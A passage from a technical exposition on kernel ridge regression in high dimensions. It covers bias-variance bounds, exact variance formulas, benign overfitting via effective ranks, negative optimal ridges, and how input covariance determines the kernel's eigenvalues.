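In simulations by Liang and Rakhlin, the test error was also generally lowest at an intermediate rate of decay, which they call the "sweet spot". They attribute the higher errors to variance when the decay is faster and to bias when it is slower. They fitted a Gaussian kernel to Gaussian inputs. The target was a sum of 100 kernel functions at random centres, and the noise had standard deviation 0.1. They varied η from e^(-2) to e², first with d = 200 and n from 400 to 4,000, then with n = 200 and d from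 400 to 4,000.

### Exact formulas change the variance result

An upper bound can produce a trade-off that the estimator doesn't have. *Deep learning* makes it possible to check this, because it keeps Σ in the trace instead of replacing it with ‖Σ‖. It assumes in addition that the average of 1/s_j stays bounded. In the proportional limit, variance and bias then take the form they have in linear ridge regression. They depend on a threshold ν, the effective ridge, measured here on the scale of the input eigenvalues. It solves

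n = dρ/ν + Σ_j s_j/(s_j + ν).

Directions with s_j well above ν are learned, and those well below it are mostly missed. With df2 = Σ_j s_j²/(s_j + ν)², the variance is

V = σ²·df2/(n − df2).

For the three decays in the table, with their values of ρ, the linearised model gives variances very different from V̄. At n = 5d the variance is 0.15σ² for fast decay, 0.17σ² for linear and 0.16σ² for slow, so the decay has almost no effect on it here. The bound, even without its factor of 8, falls from 14.29σ² for fast decay to 0.19σ² for slow.

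When n > d, adding a ridge can only lower the variance, so the variance is largest at ρ = 0, which is ordinary least squares. Rescaling the input directions does not change the predictions of least squares, so its variance does not depend on Σ. For Gaussian inputs, this variance averages σ²d/(n−d−1), or about 0.25σ² at n = 500 and d = 100. Coefficients along directions with small eigenvalues are very noisy, but new inputs vary little along those directions, so the noise has little effect on predictions. V̄ does not account for this because it replaces Σ with ‖Σ‖.

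The covariance with one eigenvalue equal to 1 and the rest equal to ε shows how much this step can loosen the bound. Its variance bound is d/(εn). Without the large direction, ‖Σ‖ would be ε and the same calculation would give d/n. So one direction out of d inflates the bound by a factor of 1/ε, although it adds only about σ²/n to the actual variance.

When d is larger than n, the variance depends on the decay. Least squares can then fit the noise exactly, and only many weak directions together with the ridge keep that noise out of the strong directions. At d = 5n, the exact formula gives a variance of 0.59σ² for fast decay, 0.11σ² for linear and 0.06σ² for slow.

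In the simulations with n > d, the nonlinear part of the kernel probably raises the error when the eigenvalues decay fast. The linear approximation treats this part as a fixed ridge. At η = e^(-2) and d = 200, the second input eigenvalue is only 0.007 times the first, so the inputs are nearly one-dimensional and the approximation does not apply. At η = 1/e, the input variance is spread over the equivalent of about 50 equal directions, measured by (Tr Σ)²/Tr(Σ²). These directions give roughly 1,300 pairwise products, which cannot act as a ridge because they do not outnumber the 4,000 samples.

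By the exact formula, the variance can vanish at a fixed n/d only if df2/n goes to zero. This cannot happen if the average of 1/s_j stays bounded. At least half of the directions then have eigenvalues above a positive constant, and the threshold ν stays bounded because it is at most (dρ + Tr(Σ))/n. So df2 grows in proportion to d, and the variance stays above a positive multiple of σ². Liang and Rakhlin point out that convergence is impossible for isotropic inputs, the simplest case, because the variance itself stays large, not just its bound.

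### Which examples the theorem supports

The theorem assumes that n/d stays bounded, but in three of the four examples it tends to zero or infinity. For the second and fourth, this is mostly a matter of wording, because one can fix n/d at a large or small value, let d grow until the theorem applies, and then repeat with a more extreme ratio. Each more extreme ratio gives a smaller limiting bound.

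This does not work for the power law, because the required ratio grows with d. At any fixed n/d, the variance bound is of order d^α and diverges. The sample size that balances the two terms, d^(1+2α), is at least d² when α ≥ 1/2. With that many samples, the data can determine quadratic terms, so a linear approximation with a constant ridge no longer describes the kernel.

The remainder causes a second problem. The theorem's statement gives it as d^(-m/(8+m)), or about 1/d for Gaussian inputs, and treats γ as a constant. The published proof has

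(8σ²/γ²)·d^(-1),

up to logarithms. For s_j = j^(-α), this is of order d^(4α−1), which vanishes only if α < 1/4. The error bound for the linear approximation led to the same condition. Liang and Rakhlin state the example for all α between 0 and 1 and add that α ≥ 1 is similar, but their proof does not cover most of this range. This is a limit of the proof, and the estimator itself may do better.

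Low-rank inputs are the only example in which the bound can vanish with n/d held fixed. Here γ is of order ε², so the remainder is of order 1/(ε⁴d), while the main terms are of order ε. Choosing ε = d^(-1/5) makes these equal in order, so the whole bound falls like d^(-1/5) for targets of bounded norm.

### A bounded norm makes the target nearly constant

The condition that ‖f*‖ stays bounded excludes most functions of interest here, because the kernel changes with d. For a fixed kernel, it is a standard assumption.

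Suppose we ignore the data and predict the constant f*(0) everywhere. Since f*(x) is the inner product of f* with K(x, ·), the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(f*(x) − f*(0))² ≤ ‖f*‖²·(K(x,x) − 2K(x,0) + K(0,0)) = ‖f*‖²·(h(‖x‖²/d) − h(0)).

On average, the right-hand side is about ‖f*‖²·(h(t) − h(0)). This expression equals B̄ in all the examples and tables above. The bias bound, as Liang and Rakhlin evaluate it, is therefore no better than the guarantee for a constant prediction.

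The actual variation of f* is smaller still. For Gaussian inputs, the Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of f*(x) by ‖Σ‖ times its average squared gradient. The same kind of calculation shows that the squared gradient at x is at most

‖f*‖²·(h'(u) + u·h''(u))/d, with u = ‖x‖²/d.

So if ‖f*‖ stays bounded, the variance of the target is at most of order 1/d. Predicting the average of the training labels then gives an excess risk of order 1/d + σ²/n, regardless of how the eigenvalues decay. This risk goes to zero even for isotropic inputs, where the variance of ridgeless regression stays constant. A small error in such a problem is therefore not evidence that a method has learned a signal.

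Conversely, the norm of an ordinary function such as f*(x) = x_1 grows without bound as d increases. The linear part of the kernel is h'(0)⟨x, x'⟩/d, so the squared norm of x_1 is d/h'(0), or d/2 for the exponential kernel. With d = 1,000 and t = 0.5, B̄ is about 860, although x_1 has variance at most 1. To keep the norm bounded, the target would have to shrink to a multiple of x_1/√d.

Donhauser and colleagues raise the same objection. For kernels that are products over the coordinates, such as the exponential and Gaussian kernels, they prove that the norm of any non-constant function that is a product of a fixed number of one-variable factors tends to infinity with d. The norm of such a function is the product of the norms of its factors, and each unused coordinate contributes the norm of the constant function 1, which is at least 1 under their normalisation. If these contributions stay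 bounded away from 1, their product grows exponentially with d. If they approach 1, the kernel in each coordinate must become almost constant, and the norm of any non-constant factor then diverges. They also estimated the norm of x_1 on the cube [0,1]^d from 7,500 noise-free samples, and found that it grows with d for the Laplace kernel too.

A diverging bound does not mean that the estimator fails. For a linear target f*(x) = ⟨v, x⟩, with v_j the component of v along the j-th eigenvector of Σ, the exact bias in the proportional limit is

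B = Σ_j v_j²·s_j·(ν/(s_j + ν))² / (1 − df2/n).

This depends on the directions of v, which B̄ ignores. Let x_1 be the leading direction, with variance 1, and let n = 5d. Ridgeless regression then misses about 2.7% of the variance of x_1 under slow decay, 0.4% under linear decay and practically nothing under fast decay. Faster decay therefore lowers the bias for this target, as Liang and Rakhlin's bound suggests, but it does so by lowering ν. For nonlinear targets, the fit is still nearly linear in this regime, so no norm or covariance within the assumptions lets it learn the part of a target that a linear function cannot capture. Donhauser and colleagues extend this limit to larger samples, where polynomials of higher degree replace linear functions.

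### How much is a matter of kernel scale

All these comparisons divide inner products by d, so faster decay changes both the relative sizes of the input eigenvalues and the range on which h acts. Dividing by Tr(Σ) instead separates these effects, because it keeps the diagonal argument of h, and therefore γ, fixed. For the exponential kernel, γ/β then stays at 2.19. The linear part becomes β·XXᵀ/Tr(Σ), so the ridge relative to XXᵀ/d is 2.19t instead of about t². For the fast decay with η = 1/e and d = 100, t is about 0.074, and the ridge rises from 0.005 to 0.16. Each term in V̄ is at most 1/(4ρ), so at n = 5d the variance bound drops from 14.29 to at most 1.6. Since the covariance is the same in both cases, most of the large variance bound in the table was due to a kernel that was too flat for the data.

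In the bias bound, the factor h(1) − h(0) no longer shrinks with faster decay, but the norm of a linear function does. For example, the squared norm of x_1 is now Tr(Σ)/h'(0) instead of d/h'(0). For small t, the bias bound for x_1 is proportional to Tr(Σ) with either scale. The trade-off that remains after rescaling comes from the shape of the spectrum, which has little effect on the exact variance when n > d.

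Donhauser and colleagues use Tr(Σ) as their standard scale but also examine others. If the scale is much smaller than Tr(Σ), the fit tends to zero away from the training points. A much larger scale makes the kernel flatter, which can help. In simulations with 2,000 noise-free samples of a cubic target, the bias of the Gaussian kernel was lowest when the scale was about d. For the Laplace and exponential kernels, the bias kept falling as the kernel approached the infinitely flat limit. No single scale is therefore correct for all kernels, and users normally choose it by cross-validation. Liang and Rakhlin expect varying the bandwidth to produce the same kind of trade-off between bias and variance as varying the covariance. They leave open whether the right bandwidth lets an interpolating fit reach the best possible rate.

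### How the error changes as samples are added

The comparisons so far fix n/d and vary the covariance. Liu, Liao and Suykens (2020), in *Kernel regression in high dimensions*, fix the covariance's type of decay and follow the error as n grows. They use the same linear approximation and allow an explicit ridge of size nλ in addition to γ. Their main variance term is Liang and Rakhlin's sum with γ replaced by nλ + γ, for three kinds of decay in the eigenvalues of XXᵀ/d. Without an explicit ridge, and for n < d, they obtain these orders:

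| i-th eigenvalue of XXᵀ/d | Variance bound |
|---|---|
| n/i | n/d |
| n·i^(-2a), with a > 1/2 | n^(1/(2a))/d |
| n·e^(-ai), with a > 0 | 1/d |

Faster decay now makes the variance bound smaller, the opposite of Liang and Rakhlin's result, and the reason is again scale. Liu and colleagues treat γ as a constant for all three decays. But if the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ/d is of order n, the largest eigenvalue of Σ must be of order d, and their theorem assumes that the eigenvalues of Σ stay bounded. In the table's second and third rows, a few directions also hold nearly all the input variance, so there is no common ridge. The table therefore describes linear ridge regression with a given ridge better than it describes nonlinear kernels.

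Liu and colleagues' description of the error curves depends less on these details. With little or no explicit ridge, the variance bound rises with n until n reaches the rank of the data. A moderate ridge moves the peak to a smaller n, and a large one removes it, so the variance falls throughout. The bias falls with n in every case. If the bias starts large and drops quickly, the total error falls, rises to the variance peak and falls again, a pattern known as double descent. If variance dominates, the curve is bell-shaped. If a large ridge makes the bias fall slowly, the error decreases steadily. Liu and colleagues found the bell shape in a simulation with d = 500, s_j proportional to 1/j and noise of variance 1, and again in ridgeless regression on 1,000 examples from a data set of songs with 90 features each.

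They also conclude that the error goes to zero as n grows with d large but fixed, but this requires the explicit ridge. For inner-product kernels and light-tailed inputs, their remainder is about σ²/((nλ+γ)²·d) up to logarithms, which falls with n only if nλ grows. At λ = 0 it stays constant as n grows, which is consistent with the proofs that ridgeless regression does not converge in fixed dimension. The bias result also requires f* to lie in the RKHS or to satisfy a weaker smoothness condition, and Donhauser and colleagues expect even the weaker condition to fail as d grows.

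### When stopping before interpolation would help

Gradient descent learns directions with large eigenvalues first, so stopping it before it interpolates leaves out part of the noise, much as a ridge does. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, determine exactly when early stopping lowers the error in the proportional regime. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d, and their labels are +1 or −1. A fraction ε of the labels is random, and the rest give the sign of a fixed linear function. The error is how often the fitted function gets this sign wrong on new inputs.

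The answer depends on the kernel only through ρ = γ/β. Define

ρ_c = π/(2(1−ε)²) − 1.

If ρ ≥ ρ_c, the error decreases throughout training, until interpolation. If ρ < ρ_c, it eventually rises, so stopping early is better. The threshold ρ_c equals the noise-to-signal ratio of the labels, where the signal is the share of their variance that the best linear predictor explains, (2/π)(1−ε)², and the noise is the rest. This ratio also gives the best total ridge for random-network targets. The threshold does not depend on n/d or on the size of a random initialisation.

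With 10% random labels, ρ_c is 0.94. The exponential kernel exp(2⟨x, x'⟩/d) has ρ = 2.19, so early stopping cannot improve it until about 30% of the labels are random. Below that level, its ridge is too strong. If a kernel's ρ equals ρ_c, its interpolating fit has a lower error than any other kernel of this type reaches at any point of training. Stopping early would not lower that error, even though the fit matches every random label.

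When ρ is too small, stopping early helps only a little. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report gains of a few tenths of a percentage point for a kernel with ρ = 1.89. An explicit ridge of ρ_c − ρ does slightly better, because it gives exactly the best fit, whereas stopping early only approximates it.

The criterion extends to covariances with bounded eigenvalues if the direction of the linear rule is random relative to the eigenvectors. On the scale of XXᵀ/d, the best ridge for such a rule is ρ_c·t, because the coefficients must be larger to produce the same labels from smaller inputs. The implicit ridge of a kernel that divides by d falls like t², so fast enough decay always makes it too weak, and early stopping or an explicit ridge then helps. If the kernel divides by Tr(Σ) instead, the implicit ridge also falls in proportion to t, so decay does not affect how it compares with the best ridge.

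## How label noise is spread over many weak directions

A nonlinear kernel gets its implicit ridge from higher-degree features, which are individually weak and far outnumber the samples. Weak directions can also provide an implicit ridge in linear regression. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows which lists of eigenvalues let a fit interpolate noisy labels and still predict well. Its theorem does not require a high input dimension or a particular kernel.

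Kernel regression is linear regression on the features √λ_i e_i(x), so the relevant eigenvalues are those of the kernel. Bartlett and colleagues assume that the rescaled features e_i(x) are independent, with mean zero and light tails, but the features of a kernel are all functions of the same input and are generally dependent.

### Two easy cases

Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, explain the intuition with two extreme cases. In the first, there are only k features, with k much smaller than n. The fit is then ordinary least squares, which projects the noise vector onto a k-dimensional subspace. The projection keeps a fraction k/n of the vector's squared length, so the excess risk is about σ²k/n.

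Suppose there are N features of equal variance, with N much larger than n. The smallest-norm fit reproduces every training label, but its prediction for a new input is close to zero because the new feature vector is nearly orthogonal to those of all the training inputs. Label noise adds only about σ²n/N to the error, but the fit also recovers only a fraction n/N of the target.

A good interpolating fit therefore needs a few strong directions to learn the target and many weak ones to absorb the noise. Tsigler and Bartlett illustrate this with 60 noisy samples of cos(3x) and the features cos(mx) for m up to 2,000. With equal weights, the fit passes through every label and is close to zero elsewhere. Dividing the m-th feature by m makes the fit follow cos(3x) and use the high frequencies to reach the noisy labels. They call this second case benign overfitting, but its eigenvalues fall like m^(-2),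 which by the calculation below is too fast for the error to vanish as n grows.

### Effective ranks and the theorem

Let τ_k = Σ_{i>k} λ_i be the total variance left after removing the k largest eigenvalues. Bartlett and colleagues define two effective ranks of this tail:

r_k = τ_k/λ_{k+1},

R_k = τ_k² / Σ_{i>k} λ_i².

Both count how many comparable directions the tail contains. If it consists of N equal eigenvalues, both are N. Otherwise R_k is the larger, and it never exceeds r_k². The split between strong and weak directions comes at

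k* = the smallest k with r_k ≥ c₀n,

where c₀ is a constant that depends only on how light-tailed the features are.

The theorem says that if k* is at least a certain constant fraction of n, or if no such k exists, the expected excess risk is at least a constant times σ². Otherwise the noise cost is

σ²·(k*/n + n/R_k*)

up to constant factors, both from above and from below. The upper bound on the excess risk also contains a signal term, of order

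‖f*‖²·λ_1·√(r_0/n)

when r_0 < n. (If r_0 is larger than n, the square root is replaced by r_0/n itself.) For a target of bounded norm and a fixed λ_1, the excess risk therefore vanishes if r_0/n, k*/n and n/R_k* all go to zero. The two conditions on the noise are also necessary. The condition on r_0 is necessary up to a logarithm: if r_0 is much larger than n·ln(r_0), some targets have an error that stays of order ‖f*‖²·λ_1.

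### Where the noise terms come from

Let z_i be the vector of the values of e_i at the n training inputs. The kernel matrix is then

K(X,X) = Σ_{i≤k} λ_i z_i z_iᵀ + A_k, with A_k = Σ_{i>k} λ_i z_i z_iᵀ.

The tail matrix A_k has expectation τ_k·I. For independent light-tailed features, its eigenvalues deviate from τ_k by at most a constant times nλ_{k+1} + √(n·Σ_{i>k} λ_i²). Divided by τ_k, this sum is n/r_k + √(n/R_k). So if both effective ranks are much larger than n, the weak directions together add about τ_k to every eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, as a ridge of size τ_k would.

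Noise E gives the i-th feature a spurious coefficient √λ_i·z_iᵀK(X,X)^(-1)E. The feature itself has variance λ_i, so this direction adds σ²λ_i²·‖K(X,X)^(-1)z_i‖² to the variance V. We can separate direction i from the rest of the kernel matrix with the formula for the inverse after a rank-one change. If we treat the rest as τ_k·I and use ‖z_i‖² ≈ n, the contribution becomes

(σ²/n)·(λ_i/(λ_i + τ_k/n))².

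Label noise adds σ²/n to the error in each strong direction, where λ_i is well above τ_k/n, just as in ordinary least squares. The k* strong directions together add σ²k*/n. Each weak direction adds about σ²·nλ_i²/τ_k², and summing over the tail gives σ²·n/R_k. The two per-direction expressions are equal at λ_i = τ_k/n, where the effective rank r_k is about n, which is why k* is the right place to split the strong directions from the weak ones.

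A tail with a fixed total variance acts as the same ridge however many directions it has, but spreading that variance over more directions lowers n/R_k, so the noise the tail absorbs adds less to the error.

### Three kinds of spectrum

For a power law λ_k = k^(-p) with p > 1, comparing the sum with an integral gives τ_k ≈ k^(1−p)/(p−1), so

r_k ≈ k/(p−1) and k* ≈ c₀(p−1)n.

The number of strong directions grows in proportion to n, so each additional sample brings more directions along which noise enters at full cost. R_k is also proportional to k. The noise cost therefore stays above a positive multiple of σ², whatever the sample size. (The exact constant follows from the formulas for the kernel's eigenvalues in a later section.)

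Now let λ_k = k^(-1)·ln^(-b)(k+1) with b > 1. The tail sum is about ln^(1−b)(k)/(b−1), which gives

r_k ≈ k·ln(k)/(b−1) and R_k ≈ k·ln²(k)/(b−1)².

The split is at k* ≈ c₀(b−1)n/ln n, where R_k* is of order n·ln n. Both noise terms are then of order 1/ln n, so they go to zero as n grows, but halving them requires squaring n.

The third kind has a fast-decaying head and a flat tail. Bartlett and colleagues take eigenvalues that decay exponentially, add a small constant ε to the first N of them, and set the rest to zero. If the head decays like e^(-k), only about ln(n/(εN)) of its directions stand out above the ridge. For N of at least order n, the excess risk for a target of bounded norm is at most of order

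(εN + 1)/n + ln(n/(εN))/n + max(1/n, n/N).

With εN = 1 and N ≥ n², this is of order ln(n)/n. The error vanishes if and only if N grows faster than n, and the tail's total variance εN grows more slowly than n without becoming exponentially small relative to n. If εN did become that small, the number of strong directions in the head would be a constant fraction of n.

The table compares these spectra at n = 1,000, with c₀ = 1 and b = 2. The flat tail has a million directions with total variance 1. The last column gives the variance for Gaussian features, V = σ²·df2/(n − df2), where the effective ridge ν now solves n = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + ν).

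| Kernel eigenvalues | k* | k*/n | n/R_k* | V/σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k^(-2) | 999 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| k^(-1)·ln^(-2)(k+1) | 190 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| e^(-k) plus a flat tail | 6 | 0.006 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| e^(-k) alone | none | – | – | about 1,000 |

The last two rows have practically the same leading eigenvalues. Without the flat tail, r_k is 1.58 for every k, so there are never many weak directions of similar variance to spread the noise over. Adding a million directions with variance 10^(-6) each cuts the error from label noise by a factor of more than 100,000.

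More data also affects the spectra differently. At n = 1,000,000, the error from label noise is still σ² for the power law, and for the logarithmic spectrum it has only fallen from 0.18σ² to about 0.08σ². If the flat tail stays fixed at N = 1,000,000 directions, its error eventually rises, reaching about 0.11σ² at n = 100,000 because n/N is then 0.1. For the error to vanish, the number of weak directions has to keep growing faster than n.

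### Why a fixed spectrum leaves so little room

For a fixed kernel and input distribution, the eigenvalues must have a finite sum, since Σ_i λ_i is the average of K(x, x). This limits how fast the effective rank can grow. Removing one more eigenvalue changes the tail sum to

τ_{k+1} = τ_k·(1 − 1/r_k).

The tail sums of a convergent series go to zero, so the product of these factors must too. Bartlett and colleagues point out that this happens only if Σ_k 1/r_k diverges. However, when r_k increases with k, the ratio k*/n goes to zero only if r_k grows faster than k. Both conditions hold for r_k = k·ln k, because Σ 1/(k·ln k) diverges, but r_k = k^1.1 grows too fast to meet the first. An increasing effective rank can therefore exceed k by little more than logarithmic factors. Among spectra of the form k^(-p)·ln^(-b)(k+1), the error vanishes only when p = 1 and b > 1.

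A spectrum with finitely many directions always has a finite sum, so its eigenvalues can decay as slowly as one likes. With λ_1 fixed, though, the total variance must stay small compared with n. Consider λ_k = k^(-p) for k ≤ N and zero beyond, with p between 0 and 1. The error vanishes if N grows faster than n but more slowly than n^(1/(1−p)). For p = 1/2, the upper limit is n². A smaller N leaves too few directions to spread the noise over, while a larger N makes the total variance, about 2√N, too large compared with n, so the tail acts as too strong a ridge on the leading directions.

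For p = 1, the same calculation gives R_k of order k·ln²(N/k), so the error vanishes if N/n → ∞ and ln(N)/n → 0. The appendix by Bartlett and colleagues drops the factor k from R_k and therefore gives a far stricter condition, that N must grow faster than any fixed power of n.

The error can also vanish for an infinite spectrum that changes with n. If λ_k = k^(-(1+a)), with a > 0 depending on n, the eigenvalues sum to about 1/a, the noise term is of order a, and the signal term is of order 1/(an). Choosing a = n^(-1/2) balances the two terms, and the risk then falls like n^(-1/2). This is much faster than the logarithmic rate, but it requires the spectrum to flatten at the right speed as n grows. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that benign overfitting is unusual for a fixed infinite spectrum and typically occurs with a large but finite number of slowly decaying directions. It is therefore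 more likely in sequences of problems where the input dimension grows, since each increase can add weak features.

### Which part of the target survives

The signal term in the original theorem depends on the target only through its norm. Tsigler and Bartlett replace it with a bound that shows what happens in each direction. Let f_i again be the coefficient of f* on the eigenfunction e_i. For a suitable k ≤ k*, the bias is at most a constant times

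Σ_{i>k} f_i² + (τ_k/n)²·Σ_{i≤k} f_i²/λ_i².

The first sum is the part of the target that lies in weak directions, all of which counts as error. The second is the usual bias of ridge regression in the strong directions, with the tail as the ridge. Up to constants, we can write both at once as

Σ_i f_i²·(ν/(λ_i + ν))², with ν = τ_k/n.

This ν is within a constant factor of the effective ridge in the Gaussian formula. In the flat-tail example, τ_k*/n is 0.001001 and the effective ridge is 0.001005.

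In that example, the combined expression implies that the fit misses less than 1/100,000 of the variance of e_1, about 8% for e_6 and about 91% for e_10. The older bound gives √(r_0/n) ≈ 0.07 for e_1, before constants, so it overstates the bias by a factor of nearly 10,000. The fit misses almost all of a target with most of its variance beyond the first ten eigenfunctions, even though the noise does no damage.

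Tsigler and Bartlett also drop the requirement that features be independent. They need the eigenvalues of A_k to lie within a constant factor of each other with high probability. For light-tailed features, this requires r_k to be at least of order n and the tail of every training input to have a squared norm of order τ_k. High effective rank alone does not guarantee the norm condition. For example, multiplying each input by √2 or by zero, with equal probability, leaves the covariance and its effective ranks unchanged, but it makes about half of the training inputs zero and the kernel matrix singular.

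Their upper bounds don't require independent features, but their lower bound on the variance does, and their lower bound on the bias holds on average over random signs of the target's coefficients. A kernel whose features depend on each other in a favourable way could therefore have an error below these lower bounds. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, extend the theory to fits that minimise other norms of the coefficients. They show that the error due to noise can vanish for every ℓ_p norm with p > 1 but can diverge for ℓ_1.

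### When the best ridge is negative

With an explicit ridge ρ, τ_k becomes τ_k + ρ wherever it acts as a ridge in the bounds of Tsigler and Bartlett, and the noise cost becomes

σ²·(k/n + n·Σ_{i>k} λ_i²/(τ_k + ρ)²).

A larger ridge lowers the variance and raises the bias in the strong directions. If the tail already regularises too much, the best ridge ρ is negative, as with random-network targets and a very nonlinear kernel.

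In one example, n = 1,000, and the inputs have one strong direction with eigenvalue 1 and a million weak directions with eigenvalue 0.001. The target is the first eigenfunction, with variance 1. The tail's total variance is 1,000, so the threshold τ_1/n is 1, the same as the strong eigenvalue. Without a ridge, the fit therefore recovers half of the target's coefficient, and the bias is 0.25. The eigenvalues of the tail matrix lie roughly between 940 and 1,060, so a ridge of −900 leaves them all positive. This ridge lowers the threshold to about 0.09 and the bias to about 0.008, but it raises the label-noise error from 0.001σ² to 0.14σ². With σ² = 0.1, the excess risk falls from 0.25 to 0.02.

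Tsigler and Bartlett prove that the best ridge is negative when the noise is small, the weak directions contain little of the target, and the effective rank jumps to far above n right after the strong directions. This example illustrates all three conditions. The improvement over every non-negative ridge can then be arbitrarily large. An improvement of more than a constant factor requires ρ to cancel almost all of the tail's ridge, which is possible only if the eigenvalues of A_k are tightly concentrated.

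### The price of interpolation compared with the best ridge

A large error after interpolation may come from fitting the noise or from a target that the kernel could not learn with any ridge. Zhou, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression*, separate these two causes by dividing the test error of the ridgeless fit by the test error of the fit with the best non-negative ridge. Test error is measured on fresh noisy labels, so it includes σ².

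They use the formula for Gaussian features, which gives the test error at any ridge as

n/(n − df2) · [Σ_i f_i²·(ν/(λ_i + ν))² + σ²].

The quantity df2 depends on the explicit ridge through the effective ridge ν. Let E_0 be the value of the factor n/(n − df2) at ridge zero. Zhou and colleagues prove that the ratio of the ridgeless test error to the best ridge's test error is at most E_0 for every target. The factor is never below 1, and the bracket is smallest at ridge zero, where ν is smallest. So even the best ridge has a test error of at least the bracket's value at zero, which is the ridgeless test error divided by E_0. If the target is zero, the best ridge is infinite and its test error is σ². The ratio then equals E_0, so no smaller bound holds for all targets.

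Since V = σ²(E_0 − 1), the last column of the table also gives these ratios. Interpolation at most doubles the test error for the eigenvalues k^(-2), and adds at most 18% for the logarithmic spectrum and 0.6% for the flat tail. These bounds hold even for targets outside the RKHS, where ‖f*‖ is infinite and the signal term of the original theorem gives no useful bound. They also apply to any ridge between zero and the best one, so when E_0 is close to 1, reducing the ridge below its best value barely changes the test error.

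The effective ranks bound E_0 with explicit constants. For any k < n with R_k > n,

E_0 ≤ 1/[(1 − k/n)²·(1 − n/R_k)].

For the flat-tail example with k = 6, this is 1.014. Zhou and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which shows that E_0 tends to 1 exactly when k*/n and n/R_k* go to zero (here the definition of k* uses c₀ = 1 and replaces r_k with k + r_k). They recover the noise conditions of Bartlett and colleagues without a condition on r_0, because the r_0 condition concerns whether the target can be learned at all.

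The ratio can be close to 1 even when the error is large. With N equal eigenvalues, E_0 is at most N/(N − n), or about 1.01 for N = 100n. The test error of interpolation is then at most about 1% higher than that of the best ridge, but both fits leave almost all of a typical target unlearned. If the best ridge learns the target, so that its test error tends to σ², the ratio approaches E_0. The excess risk of the ridgeless fit then vanishes only if E_0 tends to 1.

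For a fixed spectrum with infinitely many positive eigenvalues, the limit of k/r_k determines the type of overfitting. Zhou and colleagues show that E_0 tends to 1 if this limit is zero (benign overfitting), to a finite number above 1 if it is positive and finite (tempered), and to infinity if it is infinite (catastrophic). This answers a question that Mallinar and colleagues had left open. For the logarithmic spectrum, k/r_k is about (b−1)/ln k, which goes to zero, so overfitting is benign. For a power law, k/r_k tends to p − 1, so overfitting is tempered. For exponential decay, r_k stays bounded, so k/r_k diverges and overfitting is catastrophic.

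## How the input covariance sets the eigenvalues of the kernel

The conditions for benign overfitting concern the kernel's eigenvalues, but the covariance of the inputs is easier to measure. For Gaussian inputs and a kernel that depends only on their inner product, every kernel eigenvalue is, up to constant factors, a product of input variances.

The rule applies to kernels K(x, x') = h(⟨x, x'⟩), where h(u) = h_0 + h_1u + h_2u² + … has no negative coefficients. The inputs have mean zero and covariance Σ, and each coordinate x_j is the component along a principal direction, with variance s_j. We scale the variances so that Tr(Σ) = 1, which has the same effect as dividing the inner product by Tr(Σ).

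### One eigenvalue for each monomial

Expanding the m-th power of the inner product gives one term for each monomial of degree m:

⟨x, x'⟩^m = Σ_{|β|=m} (m!/β!)·x^β·x'^β.

Here β = (β_1, …, β_d) lists the exponents, |β| is their sum, β! is the product of their factorials, and x^β = x_1^(β_1)⋯x_d^(β_d). So the kernel has a feature √(h_m·m!/β!)·x^β for every monomial of degree m.

Writing x_j = √s_j·z_j, where z_j has variance 1, turns x^β into √(s^β)·z^β, with s^β = s_1^(β_1)⋯s_d^(β_d). The monomials z^β are not orthogonal to each other. For example, z_1² has mean 1, so it overlaps with the constant function. Hermite polynomials remove this overlap. They begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z, and under the Gaussian distribution each is orthogonal to all the others. The k-th has mean square k!. If we replace every power in z^β with the Hermite polynomial of the same degree, the result has mean square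 β!, which cancels the β! in the feature and leaves

λ_β ≈ h_m·m!·s_1^(β_1)⋯s_d^(β_d), with m = |β|.

For the exponential kernel exp(⟨x, x'⟩), h_m = 1/m! and the eigenvalue is the product of variances. For any kernel with a linear term, the degree-one eigenvalues h_1·s_j are the eigenvalues of the input covariance scaled by h_1.

### Three input directions and degree two

Take d = 3, variances 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the kernel (1 + ⟨x, x'⟩)², so that h_0 = 1, h_1 = 2 and h_2 = 1. There are ten monomials of degree two or less.

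| Monomials | Formula | Exact eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.728 |
| x_1, x_2, x_3 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.2, 0.6, 0.2 |
| x_1x_2, x_1x_3, x_2x_3 | 0.36, 0.12, 0.06 | 0.36, 0.12, 0.06 |
| x_1², x_2², x_3² | 0.72, 0.18, 0.02 | 0.472, 0.161, 0.0198 |

The formula is exact for the linear and mixed monomials, which are uncorrelated with all the other monomials. The constant and the three squares are not orthogonal to one another, and their second moments form the matrix with rows (1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.6, 1.08, 0.18, 0.06), (0.3, 0.18, 0.27, 0.03) and (0.1, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03). The eigenvalues of this matrix are the remaining four exact values.

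The input variances differ by a factor of 6 at most, but the kernel eigenvalues differ by a factor of 87. The eigenvalue for x_1² is more than twice the one for x_3, so degree alone doesn't determine the eigenvalues' order.

### Bounds from a change of basis

In October 2025, Wortsman and Loureiro proved that the formula holds up to constant factors. If h is a polynomial of degree D, the kernel has one nonzero eigenvalue for each monomial of degree at most D, and

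C_1·h_m·m!·s^β ≤ λ_β ≤ C_2·h_m·m!·s^β,

where C_1 and C_2 do not depend on d.

In the proof, φ(x) is the vector of monomial features, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the integral operator are those of the matrix M = E[φφᵀ]. Each monomial is a linear combination of the Hermite polynomial with the same exponents and others whose exponents are lower by even numbers. So φ = Bψ, where ψ contains orthogonal Hermite features with mean squares h_m·m!·s^β, and B is triangular with ones on its diagonal. This gives M = BGBᵀ, where G is the diagonal matrix of those mean squares. By a theorem of Ostrowski, the i-th largest eigenvalue of M equals the i-th largest diagonal entry of G times a factor between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of BBᵀ. The remaining step is to show that the norms of B and its inverse stay bounded as d grows.

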